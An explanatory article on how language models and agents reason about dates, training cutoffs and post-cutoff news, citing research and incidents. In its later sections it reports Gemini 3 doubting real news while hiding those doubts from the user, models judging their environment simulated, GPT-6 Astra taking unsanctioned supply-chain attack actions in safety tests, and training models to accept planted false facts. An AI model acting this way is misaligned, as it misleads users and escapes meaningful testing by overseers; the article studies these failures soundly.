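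Michael Titelbaum's repair, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is for the agent to carry over its credences only in claims that it is certain, both before and after, haven't changed their truth value in between, and to work out its other credences from those. For example, the agent can carry over its credence in "the audit is on 2 March 2026" but not in "the audit is tomorrow". Titelbaum also sets out when the claims carried over contain all the relevant information. They may not if the agent never knew the date, because it then couldn't restate "tomorrow" as a date.

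This is a better model for written notes than a shift, because an agent that shifted its notes would have to change "tomorrow" to "today" and then to "yesterday" at the right moments, and it can't do that while it is paused.

### Store the date and work out the rest when reading

An agent should store dates instead of words such as "tomorrow", and work out how a record relates to the present each time it reads that record. In *Cognitive Dynamics and Indexicals*, Prosser (2005) similarly describes how one of a person's ways of thinking about a day can persist while another changes along with the word. In a record, the stored date can be the part that persists, and the agent can recalculate the part that changes.

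| What someone says on 1 March 2026 | What the agent stores | What it works out on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "The audit is tomorrow." | The plan on 1 March 2026 was to hold the audit on 2 March 2026. | The planned date was 183 days ago. |
| "The insurance runs out a year from today." | On 1 March 2026, the expiry date was 1 March 2027. | There are 181 days left if nobody has changed the policy. |
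| "Lena joined last month." | Lena joined in February 2026. | She joined about seven months ago. |
| "Rosa approves payments." | Rosa approved payments on 1 March 2026. | The information is 184 days old. |

The last row is in the present tense, so its meaning depends on when it was written, even though it contains no word like "today". Statements with words such as "current", "new", "still" and "upcoming" also need a date. Adding a date keeps the record true but doesn't show whether Rosa still approves payments, so the agent also needs to know how quickly such facts tend to change.

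An agent has to interpret words like "today" and "tomorrow" relative to the date they were written. If it reads an email on 1 March in which a colleague wrote on 27 February that the audit was "tomorrow", the audit was on 28 February. The time zone can matter too, since "tonight" may fall on different dates for the user and the server. The agent should keep the original wording and its date beside the converted date so that it can correct a faulty conversion later. The converted date shouldn't be more precise than the wording. If someone wrote "last month" in March 2026, the agent can record "February 2026" but not a particular day.

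The results in the right-hand column are for immediate use only. If the agent writes "181 days left" in its notes without a date, the note will be wrong the next day. An agent that finds it months later may make the same kind of error as one that reads "tonight" in an old note.

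## Do language models know what year it is?

An agent that stores dates still needs today's date to work out what its records mean now. If its software doesn't provide the date, the agent has to guess. The end of its training data is a natural place to start, but people only use a model after that point, so a model that assumes today is its training cutoff always guesses too early.

Training encourages this mistake. When writers in the training data mention "today" or "this year", they mean a time before the cutoff. The data contains no text from the period in which people will use the model.

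### Why the best guess is later than the cutoff

A model without a clock must first estimate when its knowledge ends. This estimate tends to be too early because the training data contains so little about the final months before the cutoff. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists the model's cutoff as March 2026 but states that its knowledge of some domains may end in January 2025. An estimate based on one of those domains would be fourteen months too early. For Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, Anthropic lists June 2026 as both the training cutoff and the date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable.

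The wait for release and the period of use both make the best guess of the current date later. The waits in the table start at the end of the cutoff month.

| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Wait in months | Earliest retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4.2 | 9 June 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2.1 | 1 September 2027 |
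| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4.3 | 9 November 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4.1 | 8 September 2027 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5.1 | – |

The cutoffs are the companies' own figures, which Anthropic and OpenAI publish on their developer pages. Fable 5.2's release date is the publication date of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and its retirement date comes from TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's introduction date comes from LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026). Astra's retirement date applies to Amazon's cloud service, which also offers the model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the release column shows the date in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

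The average gap between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release is about four months, but it can be much longer. The Gemini 3 family has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, and Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 18 November 2025, nearly ten months later.

A model's best guess at the date is therefore

apparent end of its knowledge + final months it barely knows + wait for release + average time since release.

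Suppose a model has a June 2026 training cutoff, like Anthropic's current models, and correctly places it at the end of that month. It would likely be released four months later, at the end of October. If people send requests evenly over the following year, the average request arrives six months after release, at the end of April 2027, and ten out of twelve arrive in 2027, so the best guess at the year is 2027.

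The answer is less clear if users switch quickly to newer models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only ten weeks after Fable 5.1. If use instead declines exponentially, with the average request arriving three months after release, the average request date is the end of January 2027 and the chance that the year is 2027 drops to about 51%.

An agent should keep the whole spread of possible dates so that it can update on any clues it finds. Some clues rule out many dates at once. For example, Willison quotes a notice from Claude Opus 5's system prompt that mentions an event of 1 July 2026. The model's training data ends in May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Even without being told the date, the model could use the notice to rule out every day before 1 July.

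### How to find out where a model's knowledge stops

Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. In *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026), a forum user reports that GPT-5.5 gave its cutoff as June 2024, whereas the model directory Sulat lists 1 December 2025. The user suspected that OpenAI had secretly substituted an older model. Alternatively, the model may have repeated a date from training text about earlier models. A single anecdote isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

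A model's release date gives only the latest possible training cutoff, and the true cutoff may be two or ten months earlier. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates the cutoff by testing what a model knows about recent events and looking for the date when that knowledge stops. It puts the likely cutoff of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 in October 2023.

Another method uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Researchers collect successive versions of the same Wikipedia articles and look for the month whose versions the model predicts best. This method often gives a date years before the cutoff, probably because web training data contains many old copies of the articles.

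van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found a better signal in grammar. They gave models the words "In [year] there" and recorded which verb the model predicted next. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "will". The tense-based year, which the paper calls the "associative current year", is the first year y for which

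P(was or were, after "In y there") < P(is, are or will, after "In y there").

The present and future tenses count together because "In 2025 there is" could continue with "an election scheduled". In every model the team measured this way, the five verb forms averaged more than 90% of the predicted probability.

Across 13 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions), the tense-based year missed the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. The tense-based year was too early for eight models, correct for four, and too late for one, so its errors were mostly in the direction we would expect from thin coverage.

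Adding a month to the prompt ("In 2023 April there") cut the average error slightly, to 0.75 years. One model, OLMo2-7B, accounts for more than half of the remaining error, because this version of the test estimated the model's present date as January 2029, five years too late.

The methods give widely different dates for Llama 3.1, whose official cutoff is December 2023. *LLMLagBench* comes closest with October 2023. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the tense measure with months gives April 2023 and the perplexity method gives May 2019.

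Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to infer the current year from facts the models recalled. They asked four versions of the OLMo2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics. The base versions gave the answer that was correct as of the cutoff in only 4% of cases and a real but older answer in 81%. A model that worked out the date from the last Olympics it could recall would usually guess years too early.

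### A stated year that comes from later training

The team's other measure is the year a model gives when asked directly, which the paper calls the "declarative current year". The team asked the question in ten wordings, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers.

They tracked both measures through the training of OLMo2, a family of models whose training data is public. Developers first pre-train such a model to predict ordinary text. Post-training then begins with example conversations, which teach the model to follow instructions.

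The tense-based year appears during pre-training and follows the data. OLMo2 was pre-trained in two stages on different texts, and the larger model's tense-based year moved from 2022 to 2024 between the stages. The researchers also built simple statistical models by counting how often each year occurs with each tense in those texts. The year implied by the counts also moved later, from 2020 to 2024 for the exact phrase "In [year] there". The model seems to have learned a pattern in how people write about years, and post-training left that pattern largely in place.

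At the end of pre-training, the smaller model's answers varied so much with the wording of the question that they were nearly meaningless. They averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten wordings. After training on example conversations, the model answered 2023 for every wording, and the probability it assigned to its answer rose from about 6% to 60%. The post-training data ended in 2023 and mentioned that year more often than any other.

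Two further experiments tested whether those mentions matter. When the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data, the model answered 2021 however the question was worded. Learning to follow instructions was enough to make its answers consistent, but not to make them match the cutoff. When the researchers shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the stated year moved by almost exactly that amount, so that a model trained on conversations dated 200 years later answered 2223.

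This result suggests that developers could easily give models a better default by choosing dates for the example conversations that match the expected period of use instead of the period before the cutoff. But the default would still be a single fixed year, and it would go out of date while people kept using the model.

### Attempts to move the year

The researchers tried three ways of changing the year in versions of the smaller OLMo2 model, which has about one billion parameters. They wrote the year into the system prompt, trained the model on conversations with shifted years, or edited a small part of its weights. They tested the prompt method on every year from 1900 to 2250 and the other two methods on eight of those years.

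| Method | Effect on the stated year | Effect on the tense-based year |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, in a model trained with such prompts | Matched 94.6% of targets | Matched 1.7% of targets |
| System prompt, in a model without that training | Matched 50.7% of targets | Matched 1.4% of targets |
| Training on shifted years | Within one year of all eight targets | Matched one of eight targets |
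| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | Matched all eight targets | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Weight edit aimed at the tense-based year | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight targets |

No method moved both years reliably. Training on shifted years came closest when the target was near the model's original present. It moved the tense-based year exactly to 2029 and to within a year of 2041, but left it at 2022 when the target was 2223. The weight edits worked well on the measure they aimed at but barely changed the other, so a developer who checked only the edited measure would wrongly conclude that the model's sense of the present had moved.

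The 1.7% figure understates how well prompting would work for an ordinary agent. It represents six of the 351 target years, most of which are decades or centuries from the model's cutoff. Whatever year the prompt named, the tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must come from those twelve target years. The prompt therefore succeeded about half the time for dates close to the cutoff. For example, a prompt naming 2029 moved both measures to 2029.

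With 2029 in the prompt, the model's preferred tense changed at the right year, but the model still gave the wrong tense a lot of probability in other years. The researchers scored how sharply a model separates past from future years, with zero as a perfect score. The prompted model scored 0.91, compared with 0.09 after a weight edit for the same year.

### Do the two years use separate mechanisms?

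A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Van Adrichem and colleagues searched these vectors in OLMo2-7B, the larger of the two OLMo2 models, for a single direction that controls the choice of tense.

Researchers ran a language model on two prompts with different years, such as 1960 and 2040. They copied the value along one direction in the model's activations from the second run into the first and checked whether the predicted verb changed from past to future tense. It did when they made the swap at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. Swapping along a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, which were the cases where both prompts called for the same tense anyway.

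The direction also carried information from numbers that only look like years. When the researchers took the value along it from a sum containing 1789, the swap succeeded more than 90% of the time in several early layers but rarely in the last ones. The early layers seem to detect that a number looks like a past or future year, while later layers seem to depend more on whether the number is actually a year.

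The results for direct questions were less clear. The researchers switched off parts of the model a few layers at a time and measured how much the predicted year changed. The first token of the prompt often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. The other important parts of the model varied with the wording, for example between "What is the current year?" and "Current year:".

This comparison is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it appears. The tense prompts always contain the year that decides the answer, so there is an obvious place to look for it, whereas the model has to produce the current year from its weights. The two tasks would probably look different inside the model even if they used some shared information about the present. Failing to find a common mechanism in one model also doesn't prove that there is none. The attempts to change the year are better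 evidence, because an edit to a shared representation should have changed both measures.

### Larger and newer models

The models in the main experiments are small and old by current standards, so Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the prompt experiment with nine more models of up to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families.

Larger models did not reliably do better. When asked directly, the largest Qwen3.5 model and the 9-billion-parameter version both always gave the year in the prompt, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched it in 53.3% of cases for the largest model and 1.1% for the smaller one. The largest Gemma 3 model gave the prompt's year in 29.6% of cases when asked directly and matched it through tense in 25.6%, so a date in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will give the right year even when asked.

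The 53.3% matters because it covers targets across three and a half centuries. A prompt can evidently move the tense-based year a long way in some models, though the experiments with OLMo2 alone would have suggested that this was impossible. Current frontier models are much more capable than any of these, and nobody appears to have published the same measurements for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. The tense measure also requires next-word probabilities, which companies often withhold for their best models.

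The evidence on commercial models is mostly informal and about a year old. Slashdot summarises a report in The Verge that ChatGPT, when asked for the time, might give the right answer, a confident wrong answer or a refusal, all within minutes of each other. OpenAI can give it access to a system clock, but every check takes up space in the context. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite Willison's observation that a Google image model treated December 2024 as the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. They also cite a tester to whom Gemini 3 insisted that it was not 2025.

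Models have also been tested with questions that name a month but no year. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* reports that GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the title question and also said that mammoths were still alive in December. The post describes similar behaviour in GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and in models from Anthropic and Google. A person would take "December" to mean the most recent one. The models may have interpreted it as a December from the period associated with Obama or mammoths, so these answers don't show that they were wrong about the current year. The same behaviour could still lead an agent to misread "the December invoice" in an email.

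### When the prompt gives the date

Most of this evidence favours writing the date into the prompt. Doing so easily changes the year a model states, particularly if its training included prompts with a date, and an agent that can state the date correctly can use it in calculations. For example, an office agent that reads "today is 1 September 2026" can work out how old a dated note is, even if the agent's use of tense implies a different current year.

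An agent risks getting the tense wrong when it writes without doing the calculation. Suppose its notes mention an audit on 14 July 2026 and its tense-based year is still 2025. It could give today's date correctly and then write that the audit "will take place" in July. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test for such errors. They measured the next word after a short fragment, and a model has much more context to use when it has a full conversation in front of it or reasons in writing before it answers. Nobody has yet shown that a model's tense-based year affects its decisions as an agent.

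A developer can check this by giving the agent several events dated between its training cutoff and today and asking which of them are over. This is a better test than asking what year it is, because the stated year is the measure that a prompt changes most easily.

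## Why do models sometimes treat real news as false or staged?

A model may disbelieve news from around the current date even when its prompt states that date correctly. Some models have read true reports of events that happened after their training cutoff and dismissed them as errors, forgeries, fiction or parts of a test. A model that does this keeps an outdated belief despite having read the correction.

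### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google's models showed this behaviour early. In April 2025 a user noticed that Gemini 2.5 had attributed dates in 2025 to a fault in the user's computer clock, according to the forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. When the user asked about this, the model's reply included an apology but still placed 3 April 2025 about a year in the future.

The best-known case involves Gemini 3, which Google released on 18 November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day early, as Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces Karpathy's account. The model rejected his claim that the year was 2025, so he showed it articles, images, Wikipedia entries and Google Image Search results. It accused him of trying to trick it with AI-generated evidence and cited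 tiny details in the thumbnails as proof. Karpathy then realised that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model found the news and accepted the year.

Karpathy thought he had an earlier version of the model with an outdated system prompt, so it may not have had the correct date. That can't explain what happened when Alice Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter about recent events in AI, because the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the reasoning summaries that Google shows users, the model treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date" and doubted that GPT-5, an OpenAI model already in use, was real. The edits it returned gave no hint of these doubts. Another user found similar doubts in a substantial fraction of sessions in the code editor Cursor, where the model sometimes distrusted web search results too.

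The behaviour continued in February 2026, when another user asked Gemini 3 who led the US Department of War. The model searched and answered correctly, but its reasoning summary had compared the news snippets to satire or an alternate reality. For a question about a real White House broadcast, the summary described the search results as almost certainly simulated and cited the 2026 date in the prompt as further evidence. These reports show that the model could answer correctly while treating the facts as invented, but not how often it reasoned this way, because users publish the strangest summaries they see.

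### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces struck Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. Within hours, WIRED magazine asked four chatbots about it. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* (Marcus) reports that Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right, while ChatGPT and Perplexity denied it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines and misinformation on social media had caused the confusion. Perplexity objected to the premise of the question, so WIRED had presumably asked about the invasion as an established fact.

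WIRED called these answers expected behaviour because a model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was inconsistent decisions about when to search.

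Chatbots don't search the web for every question because searching takes time and computing power. Software determines when they search, and the companies don't disclose how. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used fewer resources to answer it.

The Tow Center's test shows that a search could have prevented ChatGPT's error. It is weaker evidence that the decision to search is erratic, because two days of heavy news coverage had passed and OpenAI could have changed its settings. Marcus found ChatGPT's answer already corrected a couple of hours after the WIRED test and suspected a quick fix by the company, so the denial may have lasted only a few hours. A reporter for Republic World (2026) also asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok about the capture, and by 5 January most of them answered accurately.

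### Why would a model deny what it doesn't know?

The training cutoff and the missing search explain why the chatbots hadn't heard of the capture, but not why they denied it. A model whose information ends in September 2024 could have answered that it had no way of knowing.

Perplexity's reply described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", and CJR calls the reply technically accurate because of that date. This seems too generous, since the date applies only to Maduro's position and not to the claim that there had been no invasion.

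The training text is one likely cause of such denials. Almost everything in that text about dates after the model's cutoff is a forecast, a plan or fiction, so the model can learn to associate such dates with invented scenarios. This explanation fits the Gemini 3 summaries well, because they cite the date itself as a reason for doubt. It also fits the finding by van Adrichem and colleagues that a date in the prompt can change the year a model states without changing the year its verb tenses imply.

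Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini 3 on so many tests that it learned to expect them everywhere. During a casual coding task, its estimates of the chance that it was being tested ranged from 10% to 65%. It often gave Blair a probability above 99% that its environment was simulated. If this expectation also raised its test scores, Google would have had little reason to remove it. The explanation is plausible, but the figures are poor evidence for it because asking a model whether it is being tested may suggest that it is.

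Defences against forged input may also contribute. Attackers hide false instructions in messages and web pages, and developers teach models to be wary of them. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) warns Claude that users can add text to their messages and present it as coming from Anthropic. A model could extend that caution from instructions to news. The only documented link between such a defence and a false denial is Perplexity's fraud flag, which reduced the effort spent on the answer. Nobody has shown that the flag made the model more suspicious.

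These causes could all operate at once. Separating them would require changing the date, the search tool and the apparent source of the news one at a time, and no one seems to have run that experiment.

### Surprising news under Bayes' rule

Disbelief can look reasonable. The capture of a president by a foreign army is rare, and false reports are common, so a model might conclude that a report of such a capture is probably false. Bayes' rule shows what this argument leaves out:

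P(real | report) / P(false | report) = [P(event) / P(no event)] × [P(report | event) / P(report | no event)].

The first ratio on the right compares the chance, before the report arrived, that the event happened with the chance that it didn't. The second compares how likely the report is in each case.

Suppose an event of this kind has a probability of 0.001 a month. If it has happened, many people will ask about it, so say that any given question refers to it with probability 0.01. If it hasn't, someone would have to make up this story out of all the stories they could make up, so say that the probability is 0.00001. The numbers are invented, but they show how the answer depends on the time that the model believes has passed since its cutoff:

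| Time the model believes has passed | Probability of the event before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One day | 0.00003 | 0.03 |
| One month | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Six months | 0.006 | 0.86 |
| Fifteen months | 0.015 | 0.94 |

The capture of Maduro came roughly fifteen months after ChatGPT's training cutoff. A model that estimated every other probability correctly would still treat the news as false if it believed its training had ended yesterday.

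A model may also know how much time has passed but fail to draw the right conclusion. Suppose a news story reports an event that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any given month, and that there are a thousand possible events just as unlikely. About fifteen of them will happen in fifteen months. The model can't predict which ones, but it should expect to see several pieces of news that would have seemed absurd at its cutoff. The event's improbability is a reason to think the story is fake only if the model gives too little weight to the likelihood that many surprising things have happened since its cutoff.

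The top row of the table is a special case because a model that assigns zero probability to being past its cutoff will still assign zero however many articles it reads. An agent that uses credibility-limited update with an outdated list of possible changes has a similar problem.

Part of Gemini 3's reasoning with Karpathy was sound, since all the articles and images came from one person and so were not independent evidence. The search results should have counted for more, because Karpathy didn't choose them. But a model that suspects its whole environment can dismiss the search results as well. Any observation is compatible with the suspicion that everything is simulated, so no observation supports it very strongly.

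The result also depends on how often people make up a given story. If false reports of the event were a hundred times as common as in the example, the figure for fifteen months would drop from 0.94 to 0.13. Frequent false reports may have misled the Claude 4.6 models, which denied that Donald Trump was president unless their prompt said so. Willison attributes the denial to their training cutoff and their knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. News that he was president resembled that earlier claim, which the models had already learned to reject.

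### When suspicion is justified

Fake images did circulate after the raid on Caracas. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* examined viral photographs that seemed to show armed guards leading Maduro across an airfield. A tool that detects hidden watermarks found that some were made with Google's AI. PolitiFact traced another image, which showed soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro, to an X user who said he had made it with AI. The agents in authentic pictures wore no fatigues. Other images and clips of supposed protests and celebrations contained illegible text, inaccurate flags and objects that disappeared.

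An agent that correctly called those photographs fake would still have been wrong to conclude that nobody had captured Maduro. It should estimate separately how likely the picture is to be real and how likely the event is to have happened. People fake pictures of real events at least as readily as of invented ones, so learning that a picture is fake hardly changes the probability that the event happened. The White House had confirmed the operation, which was much better evidence than any of the pictures.

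Suspicion is justified when the agent can point to something that would be more likely in a forgery than in the real thing, such as a watermark or a garbled sign. A date after the training cutoff isn't evidence of this kind. People use a model only after its cutoff, so in real use the true date is always late:

P(late date | real use) ≈ 1.

A late date is at least as likely in real use as in a test, so it is never evidence of a test. If some tests use earlier dates, a late date is slight evidence of real use.

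Other details about time can reveal a simulation. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes experiments in which agents looked after a simulated crew. Early on, the agents worked out that the environment wasn't real, because its sensor timestamps counted up from zero instead of giving calendar dates, and two readings within one watch had the same time. The equipment also showed zeros because it had never run, and the crew had placeholder names. The researchers replaced the names and timestamps, corrected the other faults and let the simulation run for 24 hours before the agents started. After that, the agents stopped calling their environment a simulation in their written reports. Agents should still treat such clues with care, since a real clock can stop and a real tool can return an old saved reading.

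An agent can also go wrong by treating the absence of faults as suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 believed a target was simulated during a security incident in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) lists the model's reasons. In one rare argument, listed at 1%, Mythos 5 noted that the software site GitHub and other sources all carried mid-2026 dates, and took this agreement as a sign of an elaborate imitation of the internet. Real websites would have shown the same dates, because it was mid-2026.

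AISI rejects the argument because a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against simulation. This follows from the rules of probability. The agent's credence that it is in a simulation must equal the average of what it would be after finding an inconsistency and after finding none, weighted by how likely each finding is:

P(sim) = P(fault) × P(sim | fault) + P(no fault) × P(sim | no fault).

If finding a fault would raise an agent's credence that it is in a simulation, finding none has to lower it. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 and expects consistent dates in 99% of real environments and 70% of simulated ones. If the dates are consistent, its credence should fall to 0.41.

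### What a late date does to a safety test

In many safety tests, researchers put a model in an invented situation to learn whether it would do something harmful in a real one. If the model takes the date as a sign that the situation is staged, the result may not apply to real situations. The model might behave better than usual because it suspects someone is grading it, or worse because it believes nobody can get hurt.

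The same belief can cause harm outside a test. Models are always used after their training data ends, so the real date would give a model the same reason to doubt its surroundings at work. An invoice agent that thinks its company is simulated might be careless with real payments.

AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how hard the effect is to measure. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) tested whether the model would, without permission, attack software that other people depend on. The model often considered whether parts of its environment were simulated. It noticed some real inaccuracies, but it also claimed others that the researchers checked for and didn't find. AISI thinks these suspicions may have contributed to some of the unsanctioned actions, but doesn't regard them as an excuse, because the model also attacked a target it had just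 described as probably real.

Models can also reach different conclusions about the same scene. In a follow-up to the July incident, AISI asked several models to investigate whether a software maintainer was a real person. Another program simulated their search results, using the original records where it could. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded that the maintainer was real. A safety test that used this scene would measure somewhat different things in different models.

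Testers can check whether the date matters by running the same scenario twice, once with a date shortly before the model's cutoff and once with the actual date. If the model's behaviour changes, the date is affecting the result. The earlier version can't mention later events, because they would create a real inconsistency.

Another approach is to make the model believe the scene. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained small models on invented documents to accept any fact placed inside a special tag in the prompt. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact and didn't mention the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts the model hadn't trained on, the belief rate rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on ten thousand other false facts.

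The exception was facts dated after the cutoff, which the models more often attributed to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger say this is because the models had no earlier knowledge of the events. Attributing a fact to the prompt counts as a failure in the experiment, but it would be a good response from an agent at work. An agent that uses a piece of news and says where it came from isn't denying the news or presenting it as its own knowledge.

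Models also have some grounds for suspicion, because testers in this research do sometimes put false facts in prompts on purpose. But not all models respond with disbelief. In early trials of the method for safety tests, the small models often acted as if the claims in ordinary test prompts were true, even without the special training.

### Newer models and developers' advice

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Gemini 3 or Maduro tests with models released since July 2026. The later evidence is indirect. By May 2026 a user reported in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* that a Gemini model in Google's coding tool had invented web links, and that its explanation was that 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app supplied good, current links for the same request. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, just before the period in question. GPT-6 Astra came out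 in September, but AISI's findings about it concern simulation in general and don't single out dates. It is therefore unclear whether the newest models still reject real news because of its date.

Developers still publish instructions that address the problem. Google's *Prompt design strategies* suggests that developers using Gemini 3 Flash add the lines "Remember it is 2026 this year" and "Your knowledge cutoff date is January 2025." From these, the model can work out how much time has passed since its cutoff, which matters most in the Bayesian calculation. But the first line will be false from 1 January 2027 unless someone updates it, so it is safer for the software to insert the current date automatically. Google also recommends turning on search whenever the model may need recent facts.

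Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts what it knows about the real world. To prevent this, the guide advises developers to declare the supplied text the only trustworthy source for the session. This would stop the model from rejecting true news, but also from questioning a forged message saying that Malik approves payments. The instruction therefore suits an agent that summarises a document its operator has already checked, but is dangerous for one that reads a mailbox.

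Anthropic's November prompt for Claude Opus 5 gives the model its cutoff, the end of May 2026, and the current date. If Claude can't search, it "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the same rule with a cutoff of June 2026. The Opus 5 prompt also includes a notice about the suspension of two Anthropic models, which specifies that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Another line explains that users can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages that give a different cutoff may be accurate. Without that line, Claude might mistake a genuine transcript for a forged one.

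The rule would have prevented the flat denials of January 2026 and also protects against believing every rumour. But it treats all unverified claims alike. In the fifteen-month example, a single question was enough evidence to consider the event very likely, so "I can't confirm or deny that" would understate the evidence. Developers who build agents on Anthropic's API also have to supply such a rule themselves, along with the date and the cutoff.

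## What errors come from outdated knowledge, and how can it be refreshed?

Outdated knowledge causes some errors that users can see and object to, such as a chatbot denying true news. Other errors go unnoticed. For example, a model may fill in an outdated function name or office-holder from its training data when nothing in the request prompts a check. The three main ways to refresh a model's knowledge are to put current facts in its context, continue its training on recent text, or edit the weights that store a particular fact.

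### Code for the wrong version

Programmers build software from libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. New versions add functions, remove others and change the parameters (inputs) that functions accept. Maintainers usually declare a function "deprecated" before they remove it. This warns programmers to stop using it, but programs that call it still run.

Outdated code is easy to miss because it can still pass a test that only checks whether the program works. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) describes tasks that a program could solve with either a current or a deprecated function. The best customised model solved 26.83% of them when only current functions counted, and 4.88 percentage points more when deprecated ones counted too.

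*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on a much larger scale, with about 124,000 test items built by tracking the public functions in 29 versions of three Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy). The models had to complete a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, or list a function's parameters from memory. The study compared results on functions that stayed the same in every version with results on functions that maintainers had added, removed or changed.

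| Model | Score on unchanged functions | Score on changed functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

The gap widens for newer versions. On PyTorch, it grew from 5.6 points for the oldest version to 11.5 for the newest with Sonnet 4.6, and from 7.5 to 24.8 with the older GPT-5.1. Letting the models reason first raised their scores, but the gap still grew almost as much.

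The training cutoff explains only part of this. GPT-5.5's cutoff is later than the release of every library version in the test, yet its gap also widened. Cipollone and colleagues think the cause is that less code for the newer versions existed when developers collected the training data.

Stating the version in the prompt hardly helped. It changed accuracy on PyTorch's changed functions by between −0.1 and 1.6 points without reasoning, and by 1.7 to 2.8 points with it. A version number helps only if the model has learned how the functions work in that version. Sonnet 4.6 had a web search tool for 16,444 of the tasks but never used it. The prompt told it to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged searching. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that, more generally, a model looks something up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and a familiar function that still runs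 gives no sign of one.

When GPT-5.5 listed parameters for PyTorch functions whose parameters had changed, about 13% of its answers were wrong. Roughly half of those were parameters from a different version, and the rest matched no version in the test.

### How accuracy falls for recent events

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) used language models to write 31,510 questions from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024. Each question asked for the outcome of an event as if it had not happened yet. A model could have learned the answer in training if the event came before its training cutoff. Otherwise, it had to predict the answer.

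The average accuracy of eight models fell over the five years from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing would score 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on questions with four options. GPT-4, whose training data ended in April 2023, scored 70.6% on four-option questions about 2021, 66.8% for 2022, 56.4% for 2023 and 51.6% for 2024. Its accuracy started to fall before the cutoff, as you would expect if its training data covered the final months thinly. The researchers counted refusals as errors, which pushed two models below 50% on true-or-false questions.

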